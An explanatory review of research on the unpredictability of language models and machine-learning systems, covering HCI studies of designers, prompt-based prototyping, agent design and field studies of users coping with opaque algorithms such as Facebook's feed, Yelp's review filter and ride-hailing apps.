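A language model's error boundary can be more literally inconsistent than Marvin's, because the model can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. Models usually choose each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023) reported that models changed their answers when researchers repeated the same question about grammar.

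Setting the temperature to zero often fails to remove chance from a model's output, although in theory it should. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one of Alibaba's Qwen models the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which most said that he was born in Queens, New York, and a few said New York City. The server groups requests from different users, and the size of the group changes the order in which the server adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Occasionally the rounding changes a token, and with it the rest of the text, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. With modified software, all 1,000 texts were the same.

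The Feynman texts differed harmlessly, but variation between runs can also determine whether a task succeeds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the instructions for a task either all at once or in pieces over several turns, as people often do in conversation. Average performance was 39 per cent lower when the instructions came in pieces. The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Another model played the user, and a real person might have noticed and corrected a misunderstanding. Still, one success in such a conversation is rather weak evidence of what will happen next time.

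The effects of rewording a prompt are harder to measure. In *Prompt Engineering Is Complicated and Contingent*, Lennart Meincke and colleagues (2025) asked two versions of GPT-4o each of 198 difficult science questions 100 times per wording. Asking politely instead of giving an order made the models more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others, but the differences largely cancelled out across the whole set. A model can therefore look stable on average even though adding "please" could change its answer to a particular question. Zhou and colleagues had similarly found that larger models were steadier overall under different phrasings but still varied in places, on both easy and hard questions.

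Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt templates comes from how answers are scored. Andong Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Rigid scoring methods, which can reject a correct answer because of its format, made the models look very sensitive to the template. When a language model judged the answers by meaning instead, much of the variation disappeared. In the dispute over emergent abilities, a strict metric likewise exaggerated a real change. Here too, the strict metric is sometimes the relevant one, for example when another program has to read the answer and fails if the format changes.

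*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on language-model agents. They measured separately whether agents succeed consistently when they repeat a task, whether they cope with reworded instructions, and whether their confidence indicates when they will fail. Across 14 models, reliability had improved only a little while accuracy had risen much more. Developers have since released stronger models, but accuracy scores alone don't show whether reliability is still improving more slowly.

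### Short sessions and long use

The toolbar experiment took less than an hour, the email task about ten minutes, and the survey by Vafa and colleagues about 12 minutes. In sessions this short, people cannot form the habits that let them use software quickly. Someone who has used a word processor for years reaches for a button without looking, and a toolbar whose contents keep changing may interfere with that. Predictability could therefore matter more after a year of use than in the first hour, although it could matter less if people gradually learn the patterns of a system that seemed erratic at first. Gajos and colleagues could not settle this with their experiment, so they called for studies of people using their own applications on their own projects.

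Short experiments also need frequent mistakes. Both versions of the email assistant were wrong half the time, so every participant saw many errors. If an assistant is wrong once in 100 emails, a participant who handles 20 has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no mistake at all. The same person handling 1,000 emails at work would see about ten mistakes, spread over weeks and mixed with other distractions. Studying how people cope with an assistant that fails every other time is different from studying how they learn about rare failures, or whether they stop looking for them.

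Players of the assembly-line game also found out about every mistake immediately. Outside the laboratory, people may learn of a mistake months later or never, and they are more likely to learn of some kinds than others. Someone who never opens the junk folder may use a spam filter for years and see all the spam it lets through, but none of the legitimate emails it wrongly removes.

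## Studies of designers working with machine learning

Participants in experiments like these use a finished system and can learn from its mistakes, but designers often have to make decisions before anyone has trained a model. User experience (UX) designers, who plan what people see and do in a product, usually deal with uncertainty by testing quick, rough prototypes on people. Since about 2017, HCI researchers have studied why this works badly for machine learning, mostly by interviewing designers or giving them a design task.

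### What a paper prototype leaves out

Suppose a team is designing an expenses app in which employees photograph receipts and a model files them under travel, meals, equipment or accommodation. With ordinary software, the designers would sketch many possible products, make a paper prototype of the best one and test it on a few users. They would fix whatever confused people and test again. Each round takes little work, and the engineers start programming only once the design has settled.

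In the sketches, the app files every receipt correctly, because a designer who draws a restaurant bill naturally writes "meals" beside it. The designer doesn't consider whether a model could do the same with a crumpled receipt in Polish, though the product might not be workable if it can't.

The paper prototype has the same gap. When a participant taps a drawn button, a designer swaps the sheet of paper for the next one. The designer can prepare a sheet with a wrong category on it, but has to invent the mistake. The finished model may confuse hotel restaurants with hotel rooms or fail on faded ink, and nobody knows this yet. Nobody knows how often it will fail either, and the app's value depends on that. Suppose that filing a receipt by hand takes 8 seconds, checking the model's choice takes 2, and correcting a wrong choice takes another 10. If *e* is the share of receipts that the model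 gets wrong, the average receipt takes

2 + 10 × *e* seconds

and the app saves time only when *e* is below 0.6. If people have to reread the receipt to check it, which takes 6 seconds, *e* must be below 0.2. A test on paper can give the team a rough idea of the seconds, but not of *e*.

Designers also use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the computer. This person can respond to receipts that participants bring along, but makes human mistakes. To imitate the model's mistakes, they would need a table of which categories the model confuses, which comes from testing a trained model.

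Revising the design is also slower. A designer can redraw a screen in minutes, but engineers may have to label thousands more receipts and retrain the model to change what it does, and the new version may fail on receipts that the old one handled. The team therefore gets its best evidence after it has already spent the money that early testing was meant to save.

Subramonyam, Seifert and Adar (2021), in *Towards A Process Model for Co-Creating AI Experiences*, compare AI with the radio tags used in travel cards. A designer can measure a tag's signal strength and storage before thinking of any product, but a model's properties depend on its data and labels, which depend on the product. If a team designing an expenses app adds a category for entertaining clients, the engineers have to train a different model, which will make different mistakes. In a study with ten pairs of designers and engineers,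 the researchers found that working with real user data helped designers decide how the AI should behave. The expenses team could take 50 real receipts and agree on what the app should do with each. This would reveal hard cases early, but it wouldn't show which of them the model will get wrong.

### A survey and thirteen interviews

Dove, Halskov and colleagues surveyed 51 UX practitioners for *UX Design Innovation* (2017), asking how machine-learning features came about in their work. Many struggled to understand what machine learning could and could not do, and to think of new uses for it. They typically joined projects after other people had decided what the product would do. One complained that design teams were just "putting lipstick on the pig". Part of the difficulty lay in how companies organised the work, since a designer who joins at that stage cannot prevent a poor choice of task,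 however well she understands the technology.

For *Investigating How Experienced UX Designers Effectively Work with Machine Learning*, Yang, Scuito and colleagues (2018) interviewed 13 practitioners who had worked with machine learning successfully. All had at least four years' experience designing products that used it, and nine had worked on products with more than a billion users. Each participant described a recent project and drew a picture of how the system worked.

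Almost all of the designers said they knew very little about how machine learning works, and only one had taken a course in it. They did not feel that this held them back or think learning more would make them better designers. Several compared machine learning to JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, as one more technology to work with. In their drawings, many put a line between the users and the technology, and one drew machine learning as a single box on the far side.

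The designers knew what machine learning could do for people. They described it in phrases such as "recognize intent", which Yang and colleagues call designerly abstractions, and illustrated these with familiar products such as autocorrect, spam filters and Clippy, Microsoft's paperclip assistant. One designer carried several voice assistants with her and gave them all the same instruction in different situations to compare their responses. The designers who knew the most examples seemed the most comfortable with machine learning. They had learned about these systems by observing their behaviour, without looking inside them.

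In companies that focused on AI, designers took half-formed ideas to a data scientist and asked whether they might work. One designer asked for a gut feeling on a scale of 1 to 10. Designers helped choose what to build only in these companies. At other companies, they usually joined after the idea existed, like the people Dove and colleagues surveyed.

Some problems appeared only after release. One participant had worked on a feature that sorted incoming messages into important and unimportant. The participant called it "scary good", but most users never turned it on or soon turned it off. They imagined handing their messages to a stranger, and doubted that the stranger could tell what was important to them when they hardly knew themselves. The team kept the technology but replaced the two labels with a few categories anyone could recognise, such as promotional material, and the new version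 was a great success. A paper prototype might have caught this problem, since it concerned the idea of the feature rather than the model's errors, but the participants thought such misunderstandings were hard to find before launch.

The survey and the interviews seem to disagree about whether ignorance is a handicap because they concern different kinds of knowledge. The survey respondents broadly understood how machine learning worked but lacked the knowledge they needed to design with it. The experienced designers who were interviewed knew how to design with machine learning without knowing much about how it worked, and many had experts nearby.

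However, the interviews are weak evidence about training. The researchers recruited their own former students and people those students recommended, all still working in the field, so designers who had struggled and left would be missing. None of the 13 designers had followed a machine-learning product from first idea to final release. They believed that more technical knowledge would not help, but the study had no technically trained group to compare them with.

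### Capability uncertainty and output complexity

Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) asked how AI differs from the other fallible technologies designers have always worked with. In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, they reviewed their own design projects, their studies of practitioners and the courses they had taught, and traced the difficulties of designing with AI to two sources.

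The first is capability uncertainty: designers do not know, while designing, what an AI system will be able to do or how well. The uncertainty is greatest at the start, when they are considering what AI could offer, because the possibilities include systems that nobody has built. A working system reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. For example, a model that processes receipts and scores 95 per cent in the laboratory may do much worse on those of an employee who spends half the year in Warsaw.

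Output complexity, the other source, concerns how many outputs a system can produce and how much they vary. A face detector either finds a face or does not, and a designer can draw both screens. A route planner is harder to design for, because a driver with three options at each of ten junctions has 59,049 possible routes. The designer draws a few of them and hopes that the interface will suit the rest.

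Yang and colleagues use these two attributes to sort AI systems into four levels of design complexity. They work through Levels 1 and 4 in detail. The table's examples for Levels 2 and 3, a route planner and a spam filter, are added here to show how a system can have one complication without the other.

| Level | Does it learn after release? | Outputs | Example product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Few and fixed | Face detection in a camera |
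| Intermediate (2 or 3) | No | Many | A route planner trained once |
| Intermediate (2 or 3) | Yes | Few and fixed | A spam filter that retrains on users' clicks |
| 4 | Yes | Open-ended | A social media news feed |

Designers have no particular difficulty understanding level 1 systems, thinking of uses for them, prototyping them or working with engineers on them, but they have trouble with all four at level 4. A news feed, for example, changes as people use it, so test results may not hold a month later, and the team has to work out how to detect errors from users' behaviour. Prototypes that run on hand-written rules are good enough for levels 1 and 2 but not for levels 3 and 4. For the higher levels, Yang and colleagues suggest borrowing from research on workplace knowledge-sharing systems, where the organisation and the way people use the software change together.

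The levels describe how well existing design methods work, not how hard a product is to get right. Yang's dissertation, *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020), gives as an example of level 1 a decision aid for doctors making life-and-death treatment choices. The message classifier from the interviews had only two outputs, and most users rejected it.

A bigger weakness of the four levels is that they describe language models less well than the two attributes do. A model whose weights stay fixed after release does not learn from new data, which puts it below level 4, but its abilities are so broad that designers may go on discovering what it can do for years. The evidence for the scheme also comes largely from one group's own projects. A better test would be to assign new projects to levels at the start and see whether the expected problems occur.

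### Is opacity a secondary difficulty for designers?

Opacity is not one of the two sources of design difficulty. A route planner may use a published, easy-to-follow algorithm and still produce more routes than a designer can draw. A face detector can be very opaque and still easy to design for, if someone has measured how often it fails and on whom. Yang and colleagues also say that most research had focused on how AI works and neglected what it can and cannot do.

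Opacity contributes to capability uncertainty but explains only part of it. If engineers could tell from a model's weights which receipts it would misfile, the team would not have to find out by testing. But capability uncertainty is greatest before anyone has built a model, and opacity cannot be the cause at that stage.

Designers who use another organisation's model face a different form of opacity. In *Designerly Understanding* (2023), Vera Liao and colleagues interviewed 23 UX practitioners and gave them a design task that involved a pre-trained model. The practitioners often worked with such models but had little support for generating design ideas for them. They wanted to understand a model's limitations, so the researchers recommend better documentation and ways for designers to try models out. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) proposes showing designers the trade-offs between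 algorithms, such as accuracy versus fairness to different groups. Both proposals would help designers understand a model's behaviour, and a company could adopt them without making its neural network easier to interpret. For the designers in these studies, secrecy and poor documentation seem to matter more than technical opacity.

### Guidelines and their validation

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft condensed more than 150 earlier recommendations into 18 guidelines. These cover first contact with a system, ordinary use, the system's mistakes, and changes over time. According to the guidelines, designers should make clear what the system can do and how well, make it easy to dismiss or correct, and tell users when its capabilities change. One guideline is to explain why the system did what it did. Several others help users cope with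 mistakes they may not understand.

The researchers revised the guidelines after trying early versions on existing products. Then 49 design practitioners looked for examples of each guideline being followed or broken in 20 popular products, including navigation apps and voice assistants. Finally, experts reviewed the revised wording. This process showed that practitioners could understand the guidelines and apply them to a range of products. It did not test whether products that follow the guidelines are better for users.

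In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2023), Tianyi Li and colleagues compared people's reactions to descriptions of a product that followed or broke a guideline, with an AI that performed well or less well. Participants read about the product rather than using it, and the experiments on explanations give reason to doubt that what people like always helps them.

A guideline can also be hard to turn into a design. Microsoft's guideline to make clear how well a system performs doesn't specify which signal to show. One of its examples is an interface that marks words in red when a language model gave them a low probability. But a model can give a low probability to words in a correct statement that could be phrased in several ways, or a high probability to a false name, so the red marks may draw readers' attention to the wrong words.

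### Choosing problems where errors are tolerable

In *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts*, Yildirim, Oh and colleagues (2023) report that practitioners find guidelines useful mostly late in the process, for refining a product, and want more help deciding what to build. During four years of work on this problem, the researchers collected 40 AI features from existing products, including spam filters, essay scoring and crop monitoring, and grouped what the features do into eight broad capabilities.

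In a pilot, they asked HCI students to think of new AI features before and after looking at slides of these capabilities. The slides led the students to consider more capabilities, but many of their ideas would still have been hard to build, and most depended on a nearly perfect model. The researchers call the pilot a failure, but it led them to look for situations in which a model that was only moderately accurate would be useful.

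They then held sessions with doctors, nurses and data scientists on how AI could help in intensive care. This time they started from examples in which a moderately accurate model was valuable. The clinicians described what they needed, and the data scientists judged what was possible. The sessions produced many ideas with little technical risk that clinicians rated as medium or high value.

This approach reduces the harm from unpredictable errors by having the team choose a task where they matter less before anyone designs an interface. If a model that forecasts a ward's supply shortages is wrong one time in five, a nurse may order some unneeded gloves, but a model that sets drug doses could not be used with that error rate. The team still can't tell which forecasts will be wrong. The evidence is modest, because the researchers changed both the participants and the method between the pilot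 and the hospital sessions, and people rated ideas rather than working products.

### Sharing technical detail and training a model

Software companies often have designers specify what users see and engineers build it, without either needing to know the details of the other's job. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* that this separation of concerns breaks down for AI, because users' needs should also shape the model and its training data. They interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers in 14 organisations.

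The division hid information that people on the other side needed. Practitioners worked around this with what the researchers call leaky abstractions, simplified representations that deliberately include some technical detail. For the expenses app, an engineer might give the designer a spreadsheet of 200 receipts with the model's answers and confidence scores. The designer might notice that all the hotel restaurants are wrong and add a quick way to switch between meals and accommodation. She could do this without learning how the network works, but she would need more than its 95 per cent accuracy figure.

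Sharing such detail takes time, and the interviews cannot show how much a team should share. The descriptions of these methods come from the people who invented them, and there is no evidence comparing the resulting products with those of teams that kept to the usual division.

Designers can also get this experience by training a model themselves. Feng, Coppock and McDonald (2023), in *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?*, asked 27 UX practitioners to prototype an AI product and present the design. A simple tool let them train a model on examples, see where it failed and change the examples. They still struggled to explain some AI concepts clearly, but the experience gave them more common ground with technical colleagues. They could also name specific risks in their designs and propose next steps for the interface and the model.

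This partly qualifies the view of the 13 experienced designers, who saw no need for more technical knowledge. Hands-on practice differs from a course on algorithms, and may teach the kind of thing those designers had learned over years at work. However, the study had no comparison group without the tool, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from training a model rather than from spending time on the task. A small classifier also behaves very differently from a language model.

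### Writing prompts

Language models removed one obstacle that the expenses team faced. A designer can now write a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary English, and have a working prototype the same afternoon. The prototype makes real mistakes because it runs on the same kind of model as the finished product. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes PromptInfuser, one of the tools that let designers work on the prompt and the screen together.

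In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched ten people with little prompting experience try to improve a chatbot that guides a cook through a recipe. The participants worked by trial and error, changing the prompt whenever something went wrong in a conversation. They tended to assume that a change that worked once would always work, and they often gave up on a change that failed once. They wrote to the model as they would to a person, and preferred to give it instructions rather than sample conversations.

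Language models have become better at following instructions since 2023, so advice from that year on how to word a prompt is out of date. Designers probably still judge prompts by a single trial, because that habit doesn't depend on the model. Suppose an old prompt works in 60 per cent of conversations and a new one in 70 per cent. A designer who tries each once will see only the new prompt succeed 28 per cent of the time, only the old one succeed 18 per cent of the time, and the same result from both 54 per cent of the time. Telling the two prompts apart reliably takes hundreds of conversations, and measurements of prompt sensitivity suggest that average results can hide changes on particular questions.

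Engineers, as well as beginners, can expect a model to respond like a person. *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* (2025) reports that engineers tried to make interactions with AI "natural", meaning like dealing with another human, and changed designs that didn't feel that way. This may make a chatbot more pleasant to use, but it may also encourage people to misjudge what the chatbot will do.

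More skill does not solve every problem. *Herding AI Cats* (2023), by Zamfirescu-Pereira and a partly different group that included Qian Yang, describes the researchers' own attempt to build a reliable chatbot by prompting GPT-3 and GPT-4. They reached about 80 per cent of their goals easily but struggled with the rest. They could not fix one problem at a time, because changing one part of the conversation affected others. No prompt reliably made the model reply that it did not know something, so a conversation that went wrong often got worse. They ended up writing tightly scripted prompts, which gave up much of the flexibility that had made a language model attractive. This is a single case, and both models are old, but the researchers kept testing after an early success, which the ten beginners mostly did not.

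In *Prototyping with Prompts*, Subramonyam and colleagues (2025) studied 39 designers, engineers and product managers as they built prototypes with generative AI. The teams could try ideas quickly using real output, but they risked fitting the design too closely to the few examples they had tried. The models' limited interpretability was another difficulty. When a prompt fails, a designer who cannot see why has to guess what to change. Opacity seems to matter more in prompt-based prototyping than in the work Yang and her colleagues studied before 2020, when changing the model was a data scientist's job.

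### Knowing what to ask for

People who use a language model face their own design problem each time they write a request. HCI textbooks describe two gaps between a person and a machine. Don Norman named them the gulf of execution (working out how to get the machine to do something) and the gulf of evaluation (working out what it has done). In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models add an earlier difficulty, because users have to turn a loose goal into a definite intention before they can act.

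They divide this difficulty into three parts. Suppose someone wants a speech for a colleague's retirement party. She doesn't know whether the model can write one that sounds personal. She also doesn't know what to put in the prompt, such as how many anecdotes to include or how formal a tone to request. And she may not know what a good speech would look like until she reads a draft and dislikes it. A word processor's menus give her some idea of what is possible, but an empty text box doesn't.

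This is a theory, and the researchers did not measure how often each difficulty occurs. It suggests that capability uncertainty, which Yang and her colleagues described as a problem for designers, now also affects users. A designer can reduce this uncertainty by replacing the empty box with a few specific tasks. Users who do only those tasks will have an easier time, but they will lose whatever else the model could have done for them.

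Another difficulty is that the same request can give different results. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, by Justin Weisz and colleagues at IBM (2024), calls this generative variability and makes designing for it one of six principles. The paper suggests giving users several outputs, pointing out how they differ, and keeping a record of earlier requests and results so that people can return to a version they liked. Under another principle, designing for imperfection, designers should assume that some outputs will be wrong or unsuitable and help users improve them.

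Showing a user several outputs gives her a choice and can also help her understand the system. *Examining Autocompletion as a Basic Concept for Interaction with Generative AI* (2022) points out that a list of suggestions shows some of what a model might produce, and that ranking them by probability can indicate how uncertain the model is. However, four drafts of a speech take four times as long to read as one, and four versions of a factual answer may all contain the same error. Showing alternatives works best when people can judge them quickly, as with pictures or short phrases. Some design researchers go further and use a system's uncertainty deliberately.

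Weisz and colleagues developed their principles from a literature review, practitioners' comments and a comparison with commercial products, and used them to design two applications. As with Microsoft's guidelines, this shows that designers can use the principles but doesn't establish how much users benefit.

### Designing with agents

Agents make this harder because each step they take can change the situation for the next. Designers have to decide when an agent should ask a question, when it should act and how someone can stop it. *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* (2026) proposes a way to design agents in which subject specialists and developers write these decisions down as an explicit policy, including the checks an expert would make out of habit. A language model may still not follow the written policy.

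*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* says that the process of developing agent interfaces is understudied and that existing research mostly helps people engineer agents. The paper classifies the design decisions involved and offers a prototyping tool called AgentUXlab.

Some researchers have returned to studies in which a hidden person plays the system. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Ruijia Cheng and colleagues at Apple interviewed eight practitioners and then ran sessions with 20 users in which a researcher played an agent that operates websites. The researcher could stage errors and risky actions so that every participant had something to react to, which is useful for studying how much control people want. But the researcher had to decide which mistakes to make, as the expenses team did with its paper prototype. *Prototyping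 Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (2025) combines a hidden person with a working model, and also replays recorded situations to see how changes to the agent would have affected the outcome.

Finding out why a real agent failed can take a long time. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Will Epperson and colleagues interviewed five developers, who had trouble finding where things had gone wrong in long exchanges between agents. The researchers built a tool that lets a developer go back to an earlier message, change it and rerun the agents from that point. In tests with 14 people, being able to go back proved important. One successful rerun doesn't show that the change fixed the problem, though, because the agents might have succeeded by chance without it.

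*How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), Anthropic's account of its own product, gives examples of emergent behaviour during development. In this system, a lead agent divides a question among other agents, which search in parallel. Early versions created 50 agents for simple questions or kept searching for sources that did not exist. Small changes to the lead agent could alter the other agents' behaviour in ways the developers had not expected. Releasing a new version was also difficult because an update could reach agents halfway through a task, as *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) explains. Anthropic gains little by inventing embarrassing problems, but a company writing about its own successful product has reasons to describe problems it has solved and leave out others.

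Most of these studies involve between five and 40 people, and rely on what participants said about their own work or did in a short session. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Melissa Pan and colleagues, draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies. The respondents build agents, and probably few were designers. In 68 per cent of cases, agents took at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to judge the results. The practitioners named reliability as their biggest difficulty. The figures are self-reported, and developers may well give stronger models more freedom now than they did in 2025. They suggest that professionals dealt with unpredictable agents mainly by keeping their tasks short. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* similarly repeats the advice to check first whether a single call to a model would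 do the job.

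## Field studies of people using opaque systems

People who use a finished product can seldom ask an engineer what its model will do or give the model a smaller task, as designers can, so they guess how the product works from what it does. HCI researchers have studied these guesses by interviewing users, watching them at work and reading what they write online. Much of the opacity in these cases came from company secrecy, which methods for explaining models cannot remove unless the company agrees to use them.

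### A news feed with a hidden filter

In the mid-2010s, Facebook's news feed showed people only some of their friends' posts. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, who roughly matched the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and income. The researchers asked each participant to imagine that a friend had shared a post with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in the participant's own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. When they missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

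The other 15 knew that an algorithm was choosing what they saw, which researchers call algorithm awareness. Only three had learned this from other people or the news. Most had noticed that some friends appeared constantly and others hardly ever, and several had reasoned that nobody could read everything hundreds of friends posted. All seven people who ran a Facebook page or group were aware, probably because Facebook showed them how many people each post reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no detectable difference to awareness, though a study of 40 people could easily miss a modest effect.

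The researchers then showed the participants two columns, one with all their friends' posts and the other with only the posts that had reached their feed. Many were angry, and some discovered they had misjudged their friends. Seven had believed that certain friends never posted. One participant said of a friend whose posts she had never seen, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person."

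The anger mostly faded. When participants could rearrange the results, they changed how often they wanted to see 43 per cent of their friends, but moved only 17 per cent of posts between shown and hidden. By the end, 21 people had come to appreciate the filter. Many of the hidden posts were exchanges between their friends, such as birthday messages, that weren't relevant to them. Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-one said they now tried to influence their feed, for instance by sorting it by date or being more careful about what they liked, and 24 were at least as satisfied with it as before. The participant who had misjudged her friendship had stopped using Facebook because she felt the company had lied to her.

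Facebook kept its ranking formula secret, and with close to 100,000 factors the formula would have been technically opaque even to someone who could read it. Facebook's help pages described the filter, but the feed itself gave no sign of it. One sentence in the feed could have corrected the mistake about the friend, while an explanation of the formula would have been useless to someone who didn't know there was one. Awareness has probably grown since then, but in 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 53 per cent of American Facebook users said they did not understand why the feed included some posts and not others.

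### Theories about a ranking nobody had seen

People who know that a filter exists still have to guess how it works. Researchers call these informal explanations folk theories. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), by many of the same researchers, describes ten folk theories that Facebook users held about the feed. Some users thought it favoured friends they interacted with, and others thought the selection was random.

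DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, in *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), looked for folk theories in people's tweets rather than in interviews. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon rank posts by relevance instead of showing the newest first. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, and the researchers collected 102,827 of their tweets in English. They classified about 10,000 by hand, of which 68 per cent were negative and fewer than 1 per cent were positive, and trained a program to classify the rest. According to DeVito and colleagues, Twitter never made the reported change, though it added smaller features to promote relevant tweets.

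Only 23 per cent of the hand-classified tweets expressed a theory of what the algorithm would do. Most of these theories were vague, such as that it would ruin the timeline or turn Twitter into Facebook. About three in ten named something the algorithm would favour, such as popular posts, posts that suited Twitter's interests, or posts it rated as relevant to the user. People with a definite theory tended to make definite complaints, such as that ranking would spoil live commentary on sport. The tweets cannot show whether the theory shaped the complaint or whether people who loved live commentary found a theory to support an objection they already had.

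Secrecy is the closest of Burrell's three forms of opacity, because the public had no reliable information about Twitter's plans. But the ranking was not yet in use, so there was no behaviour to explain. The tweets show what people feared from an algorithm, and they may have reacted differently after using one for a month. *#RIPINSTAGRAM* describes a similar protest against ranking on Instagram, where users objected to commercial motives, a loss of autonomy and a preference for whatever was already popular.

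Tweets and interviews also differ in how much theorising they show. An interviewer who asks how a feed works may prompt people to make up a theory on the spot, while a tweet has little room for one. The number of people who have a detailed theory in mind when they open an app is probably between what the two methods suggest.

### Yelp's review filter

The review site Yelp hid its filter more thoroughly than Facebook hid its own. The filter moves reviews it classes as unreliable to a separate page, and Yelp excludes them from the business's rating. But when the author of a filtered review was logged in, Yelp showed the review in its usual place, as if everyone could see it.

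In *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms*, Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2019) studied Yelp's review filter as a case of opacity that users might see as deceptive. They read 458 forum posts about the filter by 242 people, and interviewed 15 Yelp users using a tool that marked filtered reviews in grey. Only three of the 15 had known about the filter. They counted how many people in the two groups questioned or defended each aspect of it.

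| | People who questioned it | People who defended it |
|---|---|---|
| Having a filter | 33 | 32 |
| Hiding that the filter exists | 24 | 0 |
| How the filter works | 60 | 23 |
| Keeping its workings secret | 19 | 4 |

Opinion on having a filter was evenly divided, but nobody defended hiding it.

Many people tried to work out the filter's rules. The most popular theory was that it was more likely to keep reviews by active members, so people advised each other to write more reviews, make friends on the site and add a profile picture. Others thought it was more likely to remove short reviews and extreme opinions. Every theory had exceptions. One person asked, "What else can I provide to prove I was there? DNA?" after losing a review that included photographs of the meal.

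Some business owners concluded that Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. Yelp denied this, and courts dismissed the lawsuits over it. Earlier research cited by Eslami and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings between the filtered reviews of advertisers and those of other businesses. An owner who had turned down a sales call and then lost three good reviews could not see any of this from her own page, so her only evidence was the coincidence.

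Members who had written many reviews, or who had the "elite" status that Yelp gives to favoured reviewers, were more likely to defend the filter. The researchers suggest that active members may understand it better. The correlation also fits another explanation, that these members defend the filter because it removes fewer of their reviews. It rarely removes elite members' reviews, and people whose reviews keep disappearing may stop writing them.

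This secrecy was deliberate. Yelp said that people who write fake reviews would use published rules to get around the filter, and Burrell gives the same reason for secrecy about spam filters. Yelp could have told authors that it had filtered a review without telling them why. That would have satisfied many of the people who felt deceived, but it would also have let writers of fake reviews know when to try again.

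### Drivers with software for a manager

The ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft use software to assign work to drivers and evaluate them. For *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) interviewed 21 drivers in 13 US cities about this practice, which they called algorithmic management. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept each ride request. Every refusal lowered their acceptance rate, and the company could remove them from the platform if it was low.

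Both companies said requests went to the nearest driver but did not disclose what other factors the software used. One driver received a request from more than ten minutes away, saw three much closer drivers on the map, decided the system had made a mistake and refused the request. Another was willing to drive 17 miles to pick up a passenger because so few drivers were out that the request made sense.

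One Lyft driver had learned that the app searched a wider area for passengers the longer a driver waited. He switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Lyft had not told drivers that the search widened, and those who attributed distant requests to errors or to other people's higher ratings had no way to avoid them. Drivers also used the rule that the companies did announce. Some who wanted a break without losing a guaranteed hourly payment parked among other drivers, who would then get the requests.

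The main form of opacity was again secrecy. Either company could have told drivers the reason for a request, for example that the three nearest drivers had declined it, without making any model easier to interpret. Lee and colleagues think that reasons would persuade drivers to accept more of the distant requests, but they did not test this. The driver at the traffic lights used his knowledge to avoid such requests.

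Surge pricing, which raises fares where demand exceeds supply, would have been hard to predict even if drivers had known the formula, because they still would not have known how many people were about to ask for a ride. The app coloured the affected areas on a map, but these could change within seconds, and drivers often arrived to find that the higher fare had gone. More than half of the drivers did not let the map influence where they went.

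In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) studied Uber drivers for nine months and found that the company had significant indirect control over how drivers worked, although it advertised freedom and flexibility.

### Behaviour that arose in use

A deployed system can also surprise people for reasons that have little to do with its model. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only some 200 retina specialists to check them for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take weeks. Google had trained a neural network to read the photographs in minutes. Its *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) describes how the company worked with the health ministry to study the network in clinics in two provinces.

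In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 eye photographs (21 per cent) as too poor to read safely, including some that nurses thought they could read themselves. Only two clinics had a screening room that nurses could darken, which widens the pupils and gives a better picture. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Where the internet connection was slow, each picture took a minute or more to upload, and the queue grew. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part, to save them an unnecessary trip.

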